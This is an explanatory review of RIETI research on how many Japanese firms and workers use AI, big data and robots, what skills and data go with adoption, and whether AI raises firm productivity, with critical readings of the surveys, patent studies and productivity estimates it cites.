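# RIETI research on AI, big data and firm productivity in Japan

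## How many Japanese firms and workers use AI, big data and robots?

The Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI) is a Japanese public research institute affiliated with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). It is legally an incorporated administrative agency, which operates at arm's length from its ministry, but its address is the eleventh floor of METI's annex in central Tokyo, according to its magazine, *Highlight 107* (2026). Its economists publish discussion papers, which state the authors' views and not the institute's.

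Since the mid-2010s, much of this research has dealt with artificial intelligence, big data, robots and the Internet of Things (machines and products that report data over a network). Masayuki Morikawa, the RIETI economist behind most of the surveys, explains in *日本企業・労働者のAI利用と生産性* (2024; English version, *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Productivity*, 2024) that policymakers were growing more interested in AI, but hardly any statistics existed on who used it. In his 2026 slides, *経済成長戦略と生産性*, Morikawa puts Japan's potential growth rate, the pace the economy can sustain, at 0.4% a year. At that rate, a technology that adds even a few tenths of a percentage point matters a great deal to an economics ministry.

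RIETI's researchers use three kinds of evidence: questionnaires sent to firms, online surveys of workers, and patents matched to firms' accounts in METI's annual Basic Survey of Japanese Business Structure and Activities (the Basic Survey). *Evidence on Firm Productivity, Organizational Restructuring, and Reallocation in Japan* (Inui, Kim and Kwon, 2026), for example, uses AI-related patent applications to identify firms that develop AI. Morikawa points out that patents don't help in counting users, because they describe the firms that make the technology. A supermarket chain that forecasts demand with bought-in software has no AI patents, so the adoption rates below all come from questionnaires.

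Three terms recur in this research. Labour productivity is output or value added per hour or per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all measured inputs together, so a firm does not score higher just by having more machines per worker. Firm fixed effects are a statistical method that compares each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between firms.

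### Manufacturers and big data in 2015

The evidence starts in November 2015, when RIETI sent Japanese manufacturers a questionnaire on big data. Motohashi (2017), in *Survey of Big Data Use and Innovation in Japanese Manufacturing Firms*, divided manufacturers' work into development, production and after-sales service, and asked which data arise at each stage and which departments use them. Development generates drawings and simulation results, production generates machine readings and inspection records, and after-sales service generates complaints, defect reports and operating data from customers' machines. Mazda used process data from its engine plants to develop new engines. Komatsu fits GPS and sensors to its construction machinery so it can tell owners when parts need replacing.

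The abstract of Motohashi's paper gives 539 replies from 4,000 firms. The paper's table of replies adds up to 592 from 4,209, a response rate of 14.1%, and is probably the better count because it breaks the total down by mailing list. One list covered all publicly listed manufacturers, another covered the larger unlisted ones, and the third came from J-Good-Tech, a public scheme that introduces small and medium-sized manufacturers to potential customers. The J-Good-Tech firms had a response rate of 25.5%, against 9.4% for the listed companies, and made up nearly half of all replies. Motohashi describes them as firms with technological capabilities, so his results may well make small firms in general look more technologically advanced than they are.

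About 80% of companies with more than 300 employees used manufacturing data in some way, roughly 20% across the whole company and 60% only in particular departments. The share was lower among smaller companies. Of the firms that used any data, about four in five used computer drawings, process data, purchasing records and customer complaints. Complaints and defect reports went to development, production and service departments, while drawings mostly stayed with development and production.

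The surprisingly high figure of 80% for 2015 rests on a broad notion of big data. Motohashi did not define the term in the questionnaire; he relied on the survey's title to make respondents think of detailed, frequently collected data. About 30% of firms using process data looked at them once a week or less, and nearly half of the firms had been using their data for ten years, since before the term became popular. Much of this is ordinary factory record-keeping. Motohashi did define the Internet of Things, as storing data on the flow of goods, from sensors for instance, and using them to add value. Only about 10% of firms were working on it, and more than half had heard of it but done nothing. The share already taking measures passed 40% only among large makers of materials for other businesses.

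### Three surveys of firms, 2019 to 2024

Morikawa's surveys cover a broader range of firms, listed and unlisted, in manufacturing and other industries, with 50 or more regular employees. They simply ask whether the firm uses AI, big data or robots in its business. RIETI drew the 15,000 firms for each of the first two rounds from the Basic Survey, so researchers can link a firm's answers to its accounts. The first round, in January and February 2019, received 2,535 replies, and the second, in October to December 2021, received 3,125. The last round, in December 2023 and January 2024, went only to firms that had answered in 2021, and 1,377 of them replied. Morikawa labels the rounds by fiscal year as 2018, 2021 and 2023.

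| Share of firms using the technology | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, all replies | 3.0% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| AI, same 647 firms | 1.1% | 5.6% | 8.2% |
| Big data, all replies | 3.3% | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| Big data, same 647 firms | 2.5% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Robots, all replies | 16.2% | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| Robots, same 647 firms | 15.0% | 18.5% | 23.5% |

The share of Japanese firms using AI more than tripled in five years, but only to one in ten. By the end of that period, twice as many firms used robots, which are a much older technology. *Use of AI and Its Impact on Business* (Morikawa, 2019), a paper on the first round, found that few firms used AI or big data but a large and growing number wanted to.

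Among the 647 firms that answered all three times, big data use rose in every round. The other rows of the table compare different sets of firms, so their fall in big data use from 7.1% to 6.6% is not good evidence that firms were giving it up. Fewer than half of the 2021 respondents answered again in 2023, and those that did were somewhat smaller, with a median of about 117 employees instead of about 129. Since larger firms use big data more, a change in who answered could produce a small fall even if no firm stopped using it. A difference of half a percentage point could also easily arise by chance in samples of this size.

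In each round, the AI rate is lower in this smaller group than among all respondents, so the group is a better guide to the direction of change than to the level. The percentages also represent very few firms. The rise from 1.1% to 8.2% is an increase from about 7 firms to about 53.

A larger difficulty is that firms answer only yes or no, and each decides for itself what counts as AI. A manufacturer that uses image recognition on its inspection line counts the same as a wholesaler whose sales staff draft letters with ChatGPT. The wording of the question also changed. In the 2018 round, firms chose among four statements about each technology, one of which was that they already used it; in later rounds they answered a direct question. The 2023 questionnaire, the first after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, stated that AI included generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.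 Some of the increase since 2021 may therefore come from firms that subscribed to a chatbot, and some from firms that only then learned that their software qualified. Morikawa himself complains that there are no figures for AI like those economists have for capital or research spending, which show how much a firm has rather than only whether it has any.

Use of these technologies differs widely between industries. In early 2019, 12% of information and communications firms used AI, four times the overall rate. Morikawa pooled all three rounds and found that these firms were about 9 percentage points more likely to use AI than wholesalers, after allowing for firm size and the education of staff. Retailers stood out for using big data, and he thinks this is probably because of the sales records from their tills. Robots were concentrated in manufacturing and larger firms. Manufacturers were 19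 percentage points more likely than wholesalers to use them, and the link with the number of employees was nearly three times as strong as for AI.

RIETI has since measured AI use in other ways. *AI Use by Japanese Firms* (Motohashi and Kim, 2024) describes a separate postal survey on AI and data, which drew 650 replies from 5,000 firms in early 2024. Konishi and Kubo (2026) took a more novel approach in *生成AI導入初期における中小企業の利用行動*, searching a cloud accounting service's monthly records for 2022 to 2025 for payments by small and medium-sized firms to generative AI providers. Firms in different industries started using generative AI at about the same time, but the industries later diverged in how widely they used it. A payment is stronger evidence of use than a survey answer, but this method misses free tools, and firms that keep their books in the cloud are presumably more digital than the rest.

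### Workers

A firm counts as using AI even if only one employee uses it, so measuring how far AI has reached people's jobs requires surveying workers. AI use among workers has recently grown much faster.

In Morikawa's surveys, 4.3% of workers in 2020 and 5.1% in 2021 said they used AI or big data in their jobs. The share using AI may have been lower, because these figures include workers who used only big data. In September 2023, he asked 13,150 workers about AI alone, including generative AI, and 5.8% said they used it at work. About another 10% used it only outside work. The share using it at work was 14.2% in information and communications, and 2 to 3% in restaurants, hotels, health care and welfare.

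Morikawa (2024), in *Macroeconomic Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Productivity*, surveyed the same people again a year later. Of the 8,269 respondents who were still working, 8.3% used AI at work in October 2024, and a further 27.8% expected to do so in the future. In 2023, 5.3% of these same respondents had used AI at work. The rate for the full 2023 sample was 5.8%, so comparing the 2024 rate with that figure slightly understates the increase.

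In his April 2026 newspaper column *How Much Does AI Raise Productivity?*, Morikawa wrote that the share of workers using AI had more than doubled in a year and now exceeded 20%. His February slides give the exact figure as 22.3% of 5,680 workers in November 2025. This survey was run not by RIETI but by the economic research institute of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Machine Industry, where Morikawa also works. The change of survey in the same year as the jump is a reason to view the increase with some suspicion.

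A second set of data indicates that most of the jump in AI use between the two national surveys is real. *Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Morikawa, 2026) uses survey answers from the same 1,609 machinery industry workers in November 2024 and November 2025, weighted to match the industry's workforce by sex, age and branch. The share using AI at work rose from 14.4% to 34.2%, even though about one in six of the earlier users had stopped. Machinery workers use AI more than most, so these shares do not represent the whole economy, but the increase, about 2.4-fold in a year, is close to the 2.7-fold increase between the two national surveys.

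If anything, all the surveys since 2023 slightly overstate national rates of AI use, though the size of the bias is uncertain. The respondents had registered with an online survey company, which was Rakuten Insight in the surveys whose method Morikawa describes. He matched the original 2023 sample to official statistics by sex and age, but this cannot correct for the possibility that people who fill in web surveys are more willing to try a chatbot. He also noticed that his 2024 respondents tended to work in industries where AI use is high.

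### Is Japan slow?

The common view that Japan lags in adopting AI is mostly right, but some of the figures people quote to support it are poor evidence.

Japan was not far behind other countries in AI adoption at first. Morikawa's figure for Japan was 3.0% of firms when, according to studies he cites, adoption was 3.2% in the United States (official data for 2019) and about 7% in Germany (2018). In 2021, 7.8% of firms in Morikawa's survey used AI, compared with 10% in Sweden, 17% in Portugal and 24% in Denmark. The European figures cover firms with 10 or more employees, while Morikawa's cover only those with 50 or more. Because larger firms use AI more, Japan would have been further behind in a like-for-like comparison.

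The OECD's *AI use in the Japanese workplace* reports that 8.4% of Japanese employees use AI at work, which is now the most widely cited figure. It is based on a survey of 22,000 workers conducted from the end of May to the end of June 2024 by the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, a public body under the labour ministry. The survey also found that 6.4% of employees used generative AI. The 8.4% estimate holds up well for 2024, since it nearly matches Morikawa's 8.3% from October of that year, but it is badly out of date as a description of Japan in 2026.

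*Why Japanese firms are being so slow to use AI* (Fitzpatrick, August 2026) nonetheless compares the 8.4% with figures from other statistics, 50% for American workers and 32% for British workers. Using Morikawa's 22.3% from November 2025 instead narrows the gap with the United States from about 42 points to 28, and the gap with Britain from 24 points to 10. The remaining gaps are still large, but it is hard to know how much they reflect differences in behaviour, because Fitzpatrick doesn't give the dates or wording of the foreign surveys. A question about any use in the past year, for example, will find more users than one about current use.

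Surveys that use the same questions in several countries provide better evidence. The OECD surveyed workers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries about AI in early 2022, and the 2024 Japanese survey repeated several of the questions. In finance, 17.8% of Japanese employees were AI users, compared with an average of 42.4% in the other countries. In manufacturing, the figures were 8.9% and 29.3%. In every country, "users" also included people who manage others working with AI and people whom an AI system manages. Japan came last even though its workers answered after ChatGPT had appeared and the others answered before. The difference in dates therefore cannot explain the gap and probably makes it look smaller than it was.

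An OECD survey compared firms with fewer than 250 employees in seven countries at the same time, the end of 2024. Japan had the lowest share using generative AI, at 23.5%, and Germany had the highest, at 38.7%. The OECD suspects that Japan lags partly because firms tend to hire cheap non-regular staff for routine work instead of automating it.

Estimates of AI use among Japanese firms have since risen, and they now vary so much that they are almost useless without the survey questions. *Over 60% of Japanese firms…* (Kyodo News, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey by Teikoku Databank, a credit research company, in which 34.5% of 10,312 businesses used generative AI. The share was 63.6% among businesses with more than 1,000 employees and 29.6% among those with five or fewer. HCAMag's *AI use at Japanese companies surges* cites Finance Ministry data showing that 75% of companies use AI, up from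 11% about five years earlier.

Teikoku's many tiny businesses cannot explain the whole difference, because even the smallest size class in the ministry's data, at 65%, is above Teikoku's largest. The ministry counted AI of any kind and Teikoku counted only generative AI, which must explain part of the difference. The choice of firms and their willingness to answer may explain more. Neither figure continues Morikawa's series, in which 10.0% of firms used AI around the end of 2023, so the gap between his figure and either of them does not measure growth. The difference between 34.5% of firms and 8.4% of workers does not show that the sources disagree, because not every employee of a firm that uses AI uses it personally. In the 2024 workers' survey, 14.5% of Japanese manufacturing employees said that their company used AI, but only 8.9% used it themselves.

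The most useful recent source on the trend is the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which asked respondents in four countries the same question about company policy two years in a row. In the ministry's *企業におけるAI利用の現状* (2026), 68.9% of Japanese respondents said their firm had a policy of using generative AI, either actively or in limited areas, compared with about 83% in the United States, 82% in Germany and 95% in China. These figures measure policy rather than actual use. Japan was last in both years, but its gap with the United States narrowed from 35 points to 14, because a year earlier the Japanese figure had been 49.7% and the American one about 85%.

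## What do firms need in order to use AI, and why has it spread slowly?

Economists call two things complements when each is worth more alongside the other. Demand-forecasting software, for example, is worth little to a shop that keeps no sales records. RIETI's researchers have examined whether skilled staff, data and company-wide organisation complement AI, and they mostly blame shortages of these for AI's slow spread in Japan. They have fairly good evidence that firms using AI have more educated staff and are more likely to share data across departments, but much weaker evidence that a lack of these things holds other firms back.

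### Skills

In Morikawa's pooled estimates from his three surveys of firms, a firm where 15% of staff hold graduate degrees is about 1.9 percentage points more likely to use AI than one where 5% do, if the two are alike in industry, size and share of ordinary university graduates (the marginal effect is 0.192 for a change in the share from 0% to 100%). That is a substantial difference, because only about 6.5% of the pooled replies came from AI users. A 10-point difference in the share of ordinary graduates goes with a difference of only half a point.

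The marginal effect for big data is similar, at 0.157. For robots it is -0.164, but this result is only weakly significant, and the share of ordinary graduates has no clear link with robot use. Education therefore seems to have little connection with whether a firm uses robots. Morikawa (2020), in *Heterogeneous Relationships between Automation Technologies and Skilled Labor*, had already found the same contrast using only the first survey.

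AI and robots suit different workforces, so they probably affect workers differently, and findings about one may not hold for the other. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), in *Robots and Employment*, estimated from price changes between 1978 and 2017 that a 1% fall in robot prices led Japanese industries to use 1.54% more robots and employ 0.44% more people, because lower costs let them expand production. In local labour markets, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised employment by 2.2%, whereas the corresponding American estimate is a fall of 1.6%. In Morikawa's surveys, by contrast, more AI-using firms expect AI to shrink their workforce than to enlarge it.

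The link between AI and education also appears among individual workers. In Morikawa's 2023 survey, people with doctorates were 14 percentage points more likely to use AI at work than people with no more than a high-school education, after allowing for industry, occupation and firm size. The difference was 3 points for master's degrees and 2 for bachelor's degrees. Morikawa takes this as a sign that AI and skills are complements, but cautions that his results are not causal. A firm with a research laboratory may employ many postgraduates and also have more uses for AI, without either causing the other. He also thinks the pattern may change as generative AI spreads.

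Motohashi and Kim asked firms in early 2024 which kinds of knowledge people working with AI need. Firms that used AI chose knowledge of the business most often, ahead of information processing. Firms that did not use it put relatively more weight on combinations of technical skills such as programming and statistics. Of the 115 AI users that answered, 105 relied on their existing staff for this work and 34 brought in outsiders. Among all the firms surveyed, 57% were not training anyone in AI.

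Motohashi and Kim conclude that technical skills are the hurdle that keeps the other firms from adopting AI, but their data don't establish this. The answers show which skills firms consider important, and a firm can rate programming highly but have a different reason for not using AI. The paper leaves the obstacles facing these firms to later research. Users may instead have learned from experience that deciding what to do with AI is harder than programming it.

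### Data and organisation

Kim and Motohashi (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of AI Use and Its Business Impact*, used the same survey to study which factors are associated with better results from AI. About half of the 5,000 firms surveyed were listed companies, and the rest were unlisted firms that a machine-learning model had identified from their websites as likely AI users, so the sample was not representative of Japanese business. Of the 137 AI users that replied, 107 gave enough information for the main analysis.

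The questionnaire asked firms that used AI to rate its effect in nine areas. Kim and Motohashi combined six of the ratings into three scores from 0 to 4. The efficiency score covers reduced routine work and savings from fewer staff, the marketing score new customers and customer satisfaction, and the innovation score new products and new business ideas. They looked at how the scores varied with the types of data a firm used in its AI, how adequate its staff's skills were, and whether it had a department that used data from across the company.

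| Purpose of AI | Data that go with better results | Staff skills | Company-wide data department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Internal, especially combined with external | No clear role | No clear role |
| Marketing | Internal; external in some models only | Internal data pay more where skills are better | External data pay more where there is one |
| Innovation | External | Internal data pay more where skills are better | External data pay more where there is one |

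The clearest result is that each additional type of internal data reduced the probability of a zero efficiency score by about 17 percentage points. Each additional type of external data reduced the probability of a zero innovation score by about 13 points. Skills and a data department had no clear link with any of the three scores on their own. If they mattered at all, it was by making data more useful.

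Skills on this measure run from 1 (inadequate) to 3 (adequate). In one of the innovation models, the estimated effect of more internal data on innovation is negative for firms with low skill scores and turns positive at a score of about 1.7, a little below the average of 1.9. Kim and Motohashi conclude from this that firms need data scientists to turn their own data into innovation. However, the skill score measures firms' opinions of their staff, not how many data scientists they employ.

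Kim and Motohashi argue that efficiency projects are often narrow. A firm can buy a system that monitors a production process or drafts internal documents, and frontline staff can introduce it without much help. Developing new products is less routine, so someone has to decide which data are relevant and what the results mean. Marketing falls in between, because sales departments can buy ready-made customer management software. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether the efficiency projects in their sample used off-the-shelf systems.

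Kim and Motohashi's conclusions on marketing are shakier. Firms with better skills seemed to benefit less from external data, and they think this may be because firms with weak staff fall back on outside data. In their conclusion, they also say that external data and a company-wide department can substitute for each other in marketing. But their estimates have the opposite sign, and when discussing those estimates they call the two complements. The table above follows the estimates because they are the better guide.

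Kim and Motohashi also defined internal data narrowly. They counted only employee, sales and customer data, although 48 of the 122 firms that answered used system logs, 42 used research data and 33 used manufacturing data. A manufacturer that develops new materials by running AI only on its own laboratory results would score zero for internal data. This may partly explain why internal data appear to matter so little for innovation.

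With only 107 firms, the analysis also cannot easily separate the effect of data from the effect of data combined with skills. Kim and Motohashi warn that the two measures are highly correlated (0.93 for internal data and 0.95 for external data). More importantly, every firm in the analysis already used AI, so the results may help explain why some users benefit more than others, but they cannot show what keeps firms from adopting AI.

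In the full 2024 survey, which includes firms without AI, Motohashi and Kim found that 41% of firms with a company-wide data department used AI, against 13% of firms without one. This comparison does not account for firm size. The median AI user had 442 employees and the median non-user 71, and larger firms are more likely to have specialised departments. A firm may also set up a data department because it has started using AI.

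Motohashi's 2015 survey of manufacturers gives a more specific idea of what such a department does. Among firms that had set a goal for using data, such as cutting costs, more than 80% reported some success, and it made little difference whether they used data across the company or only in separate departments. However, Motohashi (2019), in *AI・IoT・ビッグデータ時代のモノづくり*, reports that company-wide users were more likely to find benefits they had not planned, particularly in winning customers, reforming operations and improving production processes. He assumes that more departments bring more ideas about how to use the same data. This is a sensible explanation, but firms with a central data department may also just be better at noticing their successes.

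Two other RIETI surveys, in 2017 and 2020, are less encouraging about what firms get from data. *Study on Management and Utilization of Data Generated from Industry*, by Watanabe, Hirai and colleagues, describes the 2017 survey, which received 562 usable replies from the 6,278 firms surveyed. Using the same replies, Tatsumoto, Hirai and Watanabe (2018) found that most industries had similar averages and none was clearly ahead in results. *Management and Utilization of Data Generated in Firms*, by Watanabe, Hirai and colleagues (2021), repeated the survey in 2020 and also examined how firms work with other organisations on data.

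*The Impact of Big Data and Firms' Data Capabilities* (Tatsumoto, Hirai and Ikuine, 2021) compared the two surveys and found no significant increase in companies benefiting from big data, even though most expected to use data more in future. It also scored each firm's ability to analyse data. A higher score was associated with better business results in services, but there was no significant association in manufacturing. Manufacturers may benefit less from these skills, or the benefits may be harder to detect.

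### Why has adoption been slow?

Most of the papers' explanations are inferences. Of these, Morikawa tested only education and firm size as predictors of AI adoption among firms in general, and he doesn't show that the correlations he found are causal.

Morikawa estimates that a firm with twice as many employees is about 1.9 percentage points more likely to use AI, the same difference as for a firm whose share of postgraduate staff is 10 percentage points higher. His estimates control for education and industry, so hiring more graduates or working in more digital industries does not fully explain why large firms use AI more. In newer Finance Ministry data, reported by HCAMag, 89% of large companies use AI, against 65% of smaller ones. These figures do not show whether large firms use AI more because they have more money, more specialised staff, or more tasks for which AI might be worth the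 trouble.

A second explanation is that small firms did not know what to do. Motohashi inferred this because many manufacturers answered in 2015 that they had heard of the Internet of Things but had taken no action. In his 2019 article, he gives their share as about 45%, rather than the more than half reported in the original paper, and says about another 20% were planning to act. Firms choosing this answer did not give a reason, so the explanation is Motohashi's interpretation. It has some support, because firms that were simply not interested could choose a different answer. But he also reports in the 2019 article that inaction was the most common answer in every group of firms, including large ones, so the problem cannot have been limited to small firms.

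Firms most often give a lack of skills as the reason. In the 2015 survey, a shortage of people was the biggest reported obstacle to using data, but the firms that already used data the most were the most likely to report it. Firms that used little data were more likely to say that they had no system for collecting or storing it. Motohashi thinks that firms discover which skills they lack only after they start using data. If he is right, a shortage of data scientists may limit how far a firm gets with AI without being what stops it from starting.

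Motohashi and Kim also raise a long-standing criticism of Japanese companies, that each department buys its own computer systems and nobody plans for the whole company. They suggest that firms without an overall AI strategy invest too little in people and organisation. The gap in AI use between firms with and without a data department is consistent with this, but they did not measure whether a lack of strategy reduced investment or delayed adoption.

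Generative AI fits these explanations poorly, at least among very small firms. For *How Has Generative AI Spread among Companies* (January 2026), Konishi and Kubo studied the cloud accounting records of roughly 87,000 small and medium-sized firms. They found that first payments for generative AI rose sharply in early 2023, at the same time across industries. This differs from the S-shaped curve often expected of new technologies, which spread slowly at first among well-prepared firms and then faster as others follow. Konishi and Kubo argue that firms were reacting to the release of new models and had not been waiting to finish their internal preparations.

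Some of this jump occurred because firms had little to pay for before February 2023, when OpenAI began selling ChatGPT subscriptions. Even in information and communications, where the first wave was especially strong, the peak month accounted for only 10.4% of all first payments between January 2022 and June 2025, according to Konishi and Kubo's full paper. Construction, transport and health care had a larger second wave in early 2025.

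Use of generative AI later varied widely by industry. According to slides by Konishi (2026), *クラウド会計×5万人調査でみる生成AI活用の実態*, 40.0% of the information and communications firms were paying for it in June 2025, compared with 15.5% of manufacturers, 6.5% of construction firms and 5.9% of transport firms. Firm size made much less difference. Firms with 1 to 5 employees and those with 6 to 20 used it at similar rates, and firms with 21 to 50 were only a few points ahead. Konishi and Kubo think this is because a subscription needs little investment or preparation.

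This doesn't really contradict Morikawa's finding that larger firms use AI more, because his surveys begin at 50 employees, about where Konishi and Kubo's size comparison ends. Their comparison also leaves out firms that were not paying for any of the digital services they tracked, which are probably the small firms least likely to use AI. The evidence suggests that having 5 employees instead of 20 does little to stop a firm from buying a chatbot subscription, but it doesn't show whether a firm of 20 can do as much with AI as a firm of 2,000.

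Konishi and Kubo argue that use of generative AI differs between industries because it suits some tasks better than others. They tested this by comparing monthly payments for generative AI with payments for other digital services in 12 industries. Use of generative AI was higher where more firms paid for design and software development tools, and lower where more paid for office platforms and communication tools, after allowing for lasting differences between industries and for changes common to all of them. They suggest that office software increasingly includes AI features, so its users have less need for a separate subscription.

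The test has two weaknesses. The design category includes Midjourney, which generates images, and the development category includes Cursor, an AI code editor, so spending on generative AI appears on both sides of the comparison. This overlap would produce a positive link even if the theory were wrong. The analysis also uses industry averages, so it cannot show whether the firms that did more design work were the ones that bought AI.

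### What the researchers recommend

In 2017, Motohashi wanted the government to give small firms examples and manuals, as the German engineering industry association had done. He also called for more scientific training in subjects such as economics and business, and for common data formats so that companies could exchange detailed production data. He advised managers to set up a company-wide data department and not to judge data projects only by their expected return, since some benefits are unexpected. Kim and Motohashi also advise firms to look beyond their internal data, develop their staff and put someone in charge of AI across the company.

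Konishi and Kubo put more weight on timing and on each industry's needs. If small firms adopt AI in waves when new models appear, support has to be ready when a wave arrives. They suggest that, besides money, chances to try the tools and examples of their use may help. By March 2026, Konishi was arguing that the stage of simply making AI usable was ending, and that support should help people decide which work to hand over to it. She warns of a new gap between those who can pay for AI and know how to delegate to it, and those who cannot.

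The case for tailoring help to each industry is stronger than the case for any particular kind of help, because differences between industries were large and lasted throughout the period studied. None of these papers compares firms that received support with similar firms that did not, so it is unknown whether manuals, training or trial schemes would get more firms to use AI.

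## Are firms that use AI more productive, and is AI the reason?

Japanese firms that use AI are more productive than non-users of similar size in the same broad industry. It is much less clear that AI is the reason. Well-run firms may simply adopt AI earlier, and none of RIETI's studies of firms rules this out.

### Firms that use AI

Morikawa pooled his three surveys and compared firms that use each technology with firms that do not, controlling for broad industry, number of employees and survey year. All the differences are statistically significant.

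| Technology | TFP of users compared with non-users | Average wage of users compared with non-users |
|---|---|---|
| AI | +8.8% | +6.5% |
| Big data | +8.0% | +9.1% |
| Robots | +2.9% | +5.5% |

With the same measured inputs, an AI-using firm produces nearly 9% more than a non-user. Some of this gap probably comes from the staff rather than the technology. Morikawa measures labour in hours, so an hour of a research engineer's time counts the same as an hour of a clerk's, and he does not adjust for education in this comparison. AI users employ more postgraduates, so their measured TFP would be higher even if AI had no effect. Their higher wages are consistent with this explanation. He also counts only physical assets as capital, which leaves out spending on software and data.

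The most important result, reported in a footnote, is that none of the three technologies had a statistically significant link with productivity when Morikawa added firm fixed effects. Suppose an electronics maker was 9% more productive than its rivals in 2018, adopted AI in 2020, and was still 9% ahead in 2021. The firm would widen the gap in the table, but with fixed effects it would count as having gained nothing from AI.

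However, this is a weak test, because fixed effects can only pick up an effect from firms that start or stop using AI, and few did. Among the 647 firms that answered every survey, the number of AI users rose from about 7 to about 36 between the first two rounds. The third round adds almost nothing, because Morikawa had no accounts later than 2021 and used each firm's 2021 TFP for 2023 as well. A firm that adopted AI in 2022 therefore shows no change in TFP, whatever effect AI had, which pushes the estimate towards zero. He does not give the size of the fixed-effects estimates, so they could have been close to zero or large but imprecise. The footnote removes the best reason to think that AI caused the 8.8% gap, but it is not evidence that AI has no effect.

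There is better evidence of cause and effect for one narrow task. Morikawa cites a 2022 study by Kanazawa, Kawaguchi, Shigeoka and Watanabe of Japanese taxi drivers who used AI to look for customers. The AI cut the time they spent driving around empty and raised their productivity by about 5% on average, with larger gains for less skilled drivers. The study shows that AI can raise productivity in Japan, but it doesn't measure the effect in firms where AI handles only a small part of the work.

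AI users also expect their sales to grow by 9.4 percentage points more over the next five years than non-users do, and their workforce by 4.5 points more. For big data, the differences are 7.4 and 3.3 points, and for robots they are close to zero. These forecasts are weak evidence of AI's effect, because a firm that is already growing may be more willing to try new technology.

More AI users expect AI to cut their jobs than to add to them, but this is compatible with the expected growth in staff. A firm can expect AI to take over some of its work and still need more people as its sales grow. In the first two rounds, the question about jobs also covered robots, so some firms may have been thinking of those. Hardly any AI user expected harm to its business or productivity.

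### Manufacturers that share data

There is some evidence on how firms use big data, as well as whether they use it. Kim and Motohashi (2019), in *Use and sharing of big data, firm networks and their performance*, linked 566 firms from Motohashi's 2015 survey of manufacturers to records from Tokyo Shoko Research, a credit research company that tracks which firms trade with each other. About a third of the manufacturers shared data with suppliers and 40% with customers.

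Firms that shared data had about 11% higher sales per employee than firms that did not, after allowing for industry, size and capital per worker. The difference was about 21% for sharing with suppliers and 25% for sharing with third parties. Sharing probably did not cause these differences. The survey recorded only once whether a firm shared data, so Kim and Motohashi could not use fixed effects, and they say they leave the question of causation unresolved. They tried a standard remedy, predicting data sharing from a firm's earlier characteristics, such as its size and number of trading partners, and relating productivity to the prediction. This works only if those characteristics affect productivity solely through data sharing, which is hard to believe of a firm's size. The resulting estimates are also implausibly large, with data sharing doubling sales per employee and sharing with third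 parties nearly quadrupling it.

Sales per employee is also a poor measure of productivity. A manufacturer that buys most of its components needs fewer workers for the same sales and has more reason to exchange data with suppliers. Kim and Motohashi acknowledge this, but they had too little information on purchases to calculate value added.

Kim and Motohashi also tested whether sharing data helped firms find new business partners. They found no link with new suppliers. In the abstract they report no link with new customers either, but their tables show a weak one. Firms that shared data with customers gained about 8% more new customers. Firms with many customers were less likely to share data, and firms whose suppliers served many other companies were less likely to share it with third parties. Kim and Motohashi think such firms fear that their data will help competitors.

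### Firms that develop AI

Patents allow a better test than the surveys do, because they go back decades and cover thousands of firms. But they show which firms develop AI, not which firms use it, so a firm that buys its AI from others is counted in the comparison group with firms that have none. A firm may also patent an invention that it never uses.

Ikeuchi, Inui and Kim (2023), in *日本企業のAI導入と生産性*, matched patent applications to the Basic Survey. They used the Japan Patent Office's definition of AI patents, which covers core techniques such as neural networks, applications of AI in fields such as image processing, and any application containing certain keywords. Between 1995 and 2015, a doubling of a firm's AI patents was associated with about 1.8% higher TFP in estimates with firm fixed effects, compared with about 0.4% for a doubling of its other patents.

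They also report that the link between AI patents and productivity grew stronger after 2009. Their estimates support this, but the link for patents in general strengthened at least as much, so the change may have nothing to do with AI. In another of their estimates, for 2008 to 2019, a firm's own AI patents had no significant link with its productivity.

That second estimate tested whether firms benefit from AI developed by their suppliers and customers, to get around the problem of bought-in AI. A doubling of suppliers' AI patents was associated with only 0.04% higher TFP, and customers' patents had no significant link to TFP. Ikeuchi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confirm any spillover, which is reasonable because the supplier figure is tiny, even though it is statistically significant. The test is very indirect, however, since a bakery that buys an oven from an electronics group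 with hundreds of AI patents has not necessarily bought any AI.

Higher TFP in these studies can reflect higher prices rather than more efficient production. Researchers do not have prices for each firm's products, so they adjust sales using average prices for the industry. If a carmaker adds an AI driving system and charges more for the car, its measured productivity rises even if its factory runs as before. To see whether this might matter, Ikeuchi and colleagues counted firms' announcements in a Nikkei database of press releases. Firms announced more new products after their AI patents increased, and the link was stronger than for other patents. Some of the productivity gain may therefore come from better products rather than lower costs.

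### The 2026 study of AI developers

Inui and colleagues extended this work to 1994–2021. They calculate TFP by comparing each firm with the average firm in its industry:

$$\ln TFP_f = (\ln Q_f - \overline{\ln Q}) - \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}(S_{i,f} + \overline{S_i})(\ln X_{i,f} - \overline{\ln X_i})$$

Here Q is output, X is the quantity of each input (capital, labour, and purchased goods and services), S is that input's share of costs, and a bar marks the industry average. A firm that produces 10% more than average with 6% more of every input scores about 4% above average. Another term tracks how the average firm changes from year to year. The method assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output and that firms buy inputs in competitive markets.

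The estimated link between AI patents and TFP depends heavily on what Inui and colleagues compare:

| Comparison | Coefficient on AI patents |
|---|---|
| Between firms, ignoring other patents | 0.007 |
| Between firms, allowing for other patents | -0.006 |
| Each firm with itself over time, allowing for other patents | 0.014 |

The last coefficient, 0.0143, means that doubling a firm's AI patents is associated with roughly 1% higher TFP, compared with about 0.3% for doubling its other patents.

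Inui and colleagues treat the negative coefficient as a statistical artefact that arises because firms with many AI patents also have many other patents. But in their own table, the correlation between the two kinds of patents is only 0.42, too low to make them hard to separate in a sample of more than 270,000 observations. A simpler reading is that firms with AI patents are more productive because they patent a lot, and that they are no more productive than other firms with similar patent portfolios. The positive fixed-effects result concerns changes within a firm over time, and shows that a firm's productivity rises as its AI patents accumulate. Something else that changes within the firm, such as new management or a larger research budget, could drive both.

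The size of the effect is also uncertain. Under other standard measures of productivity, a doubling of AI patents is associated with an increase of 1.4% to 3.5%. When Inui and colleagues count only patents from the previous five years, the link is not statistically significant.

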